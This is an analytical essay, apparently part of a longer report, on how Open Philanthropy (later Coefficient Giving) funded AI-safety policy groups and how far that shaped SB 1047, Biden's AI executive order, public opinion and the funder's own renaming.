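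Opponents emphasized the connection. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things". The technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) revealed that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company whose compliance tools seemed well suited to providing the audits the bill would require. Hendrycks then said he would divest.

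The policy writer Dean Ball combined these arguments in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which appeared in the same publication. He argued that legislators badly wanted advice on AI after ChatGPT appeared, and took it from groups with effective altruist money because "they were the only ones who showed up". In his account, policymakers in Washington then heard from a wider range of experts and calmed down, but those in Sacramento did not. Ball wrote that CAIS had drafted the bill "in all but name". He added that Open Philanthropy had for years funded the campaign for more housing, one of Wiener's favourite causes.

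Ball's account of who showed up is persuasive, and the funder's money plays a real role in it because advocates need salaries. The account of Wiener's motives is less persuasive. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, said that CAIS set up the lobbying arm partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, which suggests that Wiener was already interested in the subject.

The bill also had support from outside effective altruism. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* cites a press release in which the bill's sponsors claimed the support of more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, and large unions such as SEIU and SAG-AFTRA. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to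 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

Opponents of SB 1047 also included eminent academics, among them Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, as well as the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Some of the opponents' arguments had nothing to do with donors. A coalition objected in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology.

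Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention who had paid the sponsors. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. This is awkward for Raji's side, because in the state where advocates of catastrophic-risk rules came closest to success, legislators also passed bills on deepfakes and misinformation, and those became law.

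The two camps also contradict each other about who gains from such rules. Raji and Venkatasubramanian expected them to entrench the leading AI companies, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* recounts. Investors said the bill would crush startups, but few startups can spend $100 million on training a model, and one that adapted another developer's model was exempt unless it spent more than $10 million doing so. Their better argument, which Ball also made, was that developers have less reason to release open models if they might be liable for what strangers do with them, and many startups build on such models.

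Part of Raji's case still holds despite this. She objected to licensing, which SB 1047 did not include. Anthropic, where the funder's personal ties were closest, eventually supported the bill, as did Elon Musk's xAI.

### The billion-dollar count

In November 2025 David Sacks extended the argument from one bill to public opinion on AI. He wrote on X that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion on making them afraid, according to Roytburg (2025) in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. As evidence, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

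That comparison cannot support his conclusion, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's funding. Sacks would need to show that American opinion soured as the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better point to Fortune. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

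There is better evidence of an attempt to reach the public through journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose donors include Open Philanthropy, pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg, TIME and the Guardian. The Examiner found that these reporters then wrote stories that amplified the donors' concerns. As with Horizon's placements, this raises the question of whether the host or the funder sets the agenda. Still, a few fellowships fall far short of explaining national public opinion.

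The $1 billion figure comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of what she calls AI panic. Her first count, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, found half a billion dollars in funding since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, with the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out work on nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. A later version of the count reached $883 million. According to a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, she then noticed that neither figure included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the two totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

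The $1.1 billion total is believable, since the funder's own estimate implies $450 million or more for 2024 alone. But the Future of Life Institute's $665 million corresponds to a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, in 2021, so the total mixes grants that donors paid out with money that one organisation took in. The total also makes Open Philanthropy look less dominant. Weiss-Blatt told readers that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor, but the $330 million that Campos and Schiff report is 30% of $1.1 billion.

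Weiss-Blatt does not say how much of the money went to US policy, and much of it clearly did not. Campos and Schiff describe a field that worked mostly on technical research until 2023, and the funder's grants to it also paid for conferences, student training and an institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, RAND, CNAS, Horizon and the other Washington groups described so far total roughly $200 million, nearly a third of it after 2023. That list is incomplete, but even double that amount would be well under half of the billion. However, $200 million is a lot of money in a field as small as AI policy, and critics could have used that figure to make a serious case.

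In the statement that Fortune printed, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson did not dispute the total. They said that technology had greatly improved human life, that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed. They said the funder supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This answers the accusation that the funder is hostile to technology, but not Weiss-Blatt's complaint that what looks like a broad movement depends on a handful of donors.

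The counts have kept growing. In 2026, a Bull Moose Project report said that a donor network centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. The New York Post covered the report, and *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes it. AI companies and investors were themselves spending heavily on politics at the time. The $5.9 billion is well above Coefficient Giving's own total for all causes since 2014, so much of it must be other donors' money, and some of it may have nothing to do with AI.

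## Independence, influence and disclosure: what the evidence shows

### RAND and Biden's order

The critics' best example of policy bought with a donor's money is RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which required developers to report on their largest models. Senator Ted Cruz repeated that account in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it.

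Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year, in two gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. The first was $5.5 million in April, which Open Philanthropy says he used to start a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers needed. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* dates the second gift, of $10.5 million, to October. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the second gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The first could have helped pay for it, particularly through the research fund, although RAND also has federal contracts and other ways to pay its staff.

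According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped with it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, said in VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved, and that giving policymakers research and analysis "is literally what we do". He added that AI companies had promised the White House to secure their model weights months before his centre published its report on securing them. This is good evidence that the order's rules on weights did not originate in the report, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. But Nevo was speaking for one small centre, and the drafts came from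 Alstott and other colleagues.

Cruz overreached in places. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money comes mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz. Much of his letter is about social media censorship, and for that part he cited RAND's research and federal contracts as evidence.

The gifts are also unlikely to have changed anyone's mind. Matheny and Alstott had worked together in Biden's White House before they joined RAND in 2022, and they probably formed their views on AI without a donor's influence. A more plausible charge is that the funder picked people it already agreed with and gave them the means to be heard.

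The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a similar case. While Matheny was in the White House, he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown centre Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. He did so under a law that lets universities lend staff to the government. Buchanan then helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic supported while Moskovitz held shares in the company. However, the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying him to do the job. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already share their views, though some people think this still gives the wealthy a larger voice in policy.

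RAND's drafts would settle most of these questions. They would show how much of section 4 the White House copied, and comparing them with what Alstott and Matheny had written before April 2023 would show whether their advice changed after the gifts. Cruz set a deadline of 27 September 2024 for a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone there who had worked on the order.

### Dissent and withdrawn funding

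Open Philanthropy's best evidence that its grantees are free to disagree with it is that it kept funding RAND after the study of biological attacks. Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the gifts to RAND, offered weaker evidence on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he shared a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised frontier AI companies. He then had to withdraw two journalists' names because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication, Future Perfect. The other names show independence from the companies, not from Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser's own instinct, loosely held, is that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, so a grantee who criticises the AI companies is hardly defying him.

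Another user in the same thread agreed that Open Philanthropy tolerated its critics, but guessed that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of a grant. Nobody in the thread gave an example. Still, in December 2024 Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that one donor often supplies 80 percent of a group's funding, which would give groups reason to be careful.

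Todd had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor to AI safety. He wrote that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks (such as the Foundation for American Innovation), research on digital sentience, outreach to high school students, and the rationality community, a movement close to effective altruism.

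He was right about that group. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* lists $423,500 for the think tank, following support in June 2023, and gives no reason for the exit. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", though he called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy". Good Ventures had clearly become reluctant to fund some right-of-center think tanks, but one exit grant and one vague confirmation do not establish that it dropped "many" of them.

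Muehlhauser and Todd disagreed about how much this mattered. Muehlhauser said that his team had looked for right-of-centre opportunities for years and found few good ones, and that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for them. Todd estimated that groups in the categories Good Ventures had left faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but gave more than $19 million and still left gaps. Todd's evidence for a general shortage is better, but his estimate covers all the categories together, so Muehlhauser could still be right about conservative groups.

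Good Ventures could influence the field this way without telling any grantee what to write. Its reluctance probably left AI policy with fewer conservative specialists just before Republicans took the White House and both houses of Congress. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures funded plenty of groups that worked with Republicans, such as Horizon. That answers part of the complaint, since a nonpartisan fellowship can place people in Republican offices, but a Republican senator may trust a conservative think tank more. Only a list of the groups the funder turned down, and why, would show how far politics affected the choice.

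### What survived January 2025

Trump's reversal of grantees' work suggests that money had not given them lasting control over federal policy. The rules RAND helped draft lasted less than fifteen months. According to the Washington Examiner, his administration also rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports that Anthropic had asked it to keep.

Over the same period, the policies that Open Philanthropy's critics on the left wanted, including researchers such as Raji, fared little better than those the donors' grantees wanted. Biden had told federal agencies to show that their AI tools were not harming the public or stop using them, and Trump told the White House in his January order to revise those instructions, according to Fortune (2025).

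Muehlhauser has claimed some successes, though not for the funder alone. He wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". His examples, which he hedged with "arguably", included the international network of AI safety institutes, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips and the machines that make them. He is not a neutral judge of what this work achieved, because he directed the funder's grants in this field.

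The US AI Safety Institute is the easiest of these to check. Biden's Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST, and it continued after his order ended. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Commerce to give the institute a larger role in helping the government understand and predict China's progress in AI (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). Two months later Trump's Action Plan proposed testing work for the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

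It is hard to say how much credit the funder's grantees deserve for the institute's survival. They had trained staff and developed tests that the government could use, but fear of China gave both parties a separate reason to keep it. The best evidence would come from officials who decided the institute's future in 2025 and had never worked for a grantee, if they explained whose advice they relied on.

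### Awards before and after January 2025

The funder did not respond to these losses by leaving Washington. Its listed awards to the policy groups described earlier came to $23.3 million in 2024 and $34.4 million from February to September 2025, an increase of 47 percent in a period four months shorter. (Neither figure includes the $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology, which may have come in January.)

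Much of the increase comes from longer grants. The 2025 awards included three-year grants to CNAS and for RAND's Canary project, while most of the 2024 money came with no stated term. Dividing each award by its length gives a fairer comparison, but the result depends on how long the grants without a stated term were meant to last.

| Measure | 2024 | February to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total awarded | $23.3 million | $34.4 million |
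| Per year of term, if unstated terms were one year | $20.3 million | $16.2 million |
| Per year of term, if unstated terms were two years | $11.7 million | $14.1 million |

Annual support therefore fell by 20 percent or rose by 21 percent, depending on the grant terms assumed. A one-year term is probably more accurate for IAPS, which received money in January and April 2024 and then a large new grant in April 2025. The terms of Matheny's discretionary gifts are unknown. Even with one-year terms, the funder committed about $2 million of annual support per month in 2025, compared with $1.7 million in 2024.

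This is a rough test of the funder's intentions, because a single large renewal, such as CNAS's, can change the result and the list of awards is incomplete. The list has no grants to Horizon, for example, and SeedAI's second grant, of $1.5 million, is undated and could belong to either period. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* held 2,289 grants on the day before the rename, but the newest were from June 2025. A complete list with award dates and terms would show whether the increase was real. The published figures do rule out a large retreat from groups the funder already supported.

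### Industry's political money

AI companies and investors can spend on politics in ways that Good Ventures cannot. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports candidates from both parties, has received money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report that names these donors. The committee's connected advocacy group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy.

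That one campaign matched RAND's entire three-year grant for Canary. But industry's political budget is more fairly compared with the Action Fund and the advocacy groups it supports than with all of the funder's Washington grants, because most of the grant money pays for research, training and salaries at charities that may lobby only within limits. On that basis, the industry campaign was worth more than three times the $3 million that the funder gave ARI over two years for its advocacy.

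Microsoft and Meta lost the moratorium vote by 99 to 1, so money did not settle it. Personal access to the president may have mattered more in May 2026. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had helped persuade Trump not to sign a planned order. However, Lawfare reported in October 2026 that a new executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

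### What the public can see

Open Philanthropy chose its name in 2014 partly to advertise its openness. It used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and write frankly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. In an account of the organization's change of name to Coefficient Giving, its communications director later wrote that "radical transparency didn't scale well".

The change appeared in the funder's grant pages long before it took its new name. In 2019 it published a long explanation of its CSET grant, including how the grant might do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support*, from 2024, describes a $3 million grant to an advocacy group in three sentences, none of which explains why the funder chose that group. The public could still see who received the money and how much, but was told much less about the reasons.

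After the rename, the funder replaced its central database with a separate one for each fund. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that these databases include the vast majority of grants each fund has ever made, and that new grants are usually added within a few months. Its November announcement, however, called them sets of "featured grants", which suggests a selection. Staff stopped writing summary pages for most grants in mid-2025, but the older summaries remain online. Anyone looking for all the funder's grants to RAND may now have to search more than one database.

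The exemptions matter more for Washington than the website's layout. Coefficient Giving leaves out a grant in rare cases where publishing it could endanger someone, invade their privacy or make the work much less effective, "especially if they're operating in sensitive political or legal environments". Before the rename, Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, as saved in July 2025, already said that the funder withheld some grants to groups working on contentious political issues, because the information could help their opponents prepare. AI policy had become such an issue. The funder could show how often it uses the exemption, without identifying anyone, by publishing the number and total value of the grants each fund leaves out.

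Tax records supply some of the missing information. ARI's original grant page named the group but not the body that paid. The data company Impala identifies the payer in 2024 as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, and Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists ARI among the recipients on the Action Fund's own tax return. An advocacy group can keep its donors' names off its public return, but here the donor's return names the group, so the funding would stay public even if Coefficient Giving removed ARI's name from its website.

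Grants made through donor-advised funds are harder to trace. According to Coefficient Giving, the company that employs most of the funder's staff generally does not pay grants itself but recommends them to its own grantmaking body or to outside partners, such as Good Ventures, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Horizon has received millions from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that money, if any, Open Philanthropy recommended unless Open Philanthropy or Horizon identifies the donors.

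### Whether politics prompted the rename

Open Philanthropy gave mostly commercial reasons for renaming itself Coefficient Giving. People thought of Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, which made it harder to attract other donors, and they often confused it with better-known organisations. Other donors were already giving more, and in its press release Coefficient Giving (2025) cited two funds that pool money from several of them, $125 million to reduce lead poisoning and $120 million for economic growth. Neither fund concerns AI, so the funder had a reason for the change that had little to do with the grants its critics attacked.

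Open Philanthropy also said that its mission, its values and its partnership with Good Ventures would stay the same, and that it would keep choosing causes that are important, neglected and tractable, the standard test among effective altruists. Neither announcement mentions effective altruism by name, but nothing in them suggests a break with the movement.

The communications director began reviewing the funder's public image after joining in the summer of 2024. The leadership debated a new name in February 2025 and hired a naming agency. Staff saw the result at a retreat in October, and the funder announced it publicly on 18 November. Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" that month therefore came too late to have prompted the decision to change the name.

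Earlier attacks could have played a part in the decision. Politico published its articles in late 2023, Cruz wrote to RAND in September 2024, and the February meeting came within weeks of Trump's return to office. The complaint about confusion may also have been partly political. The funder did not say which organisations people mistook it for, but an obvious candidate is George Soros's Open Society Foundations, a frequent target of Republicans. The only detailed account of the decision comes from the funder's communications director, who had no reason to dwell on political embarrassment. Notes from the February meeting, or the instructions to the naming agency, would show whether anyone raised that concern.
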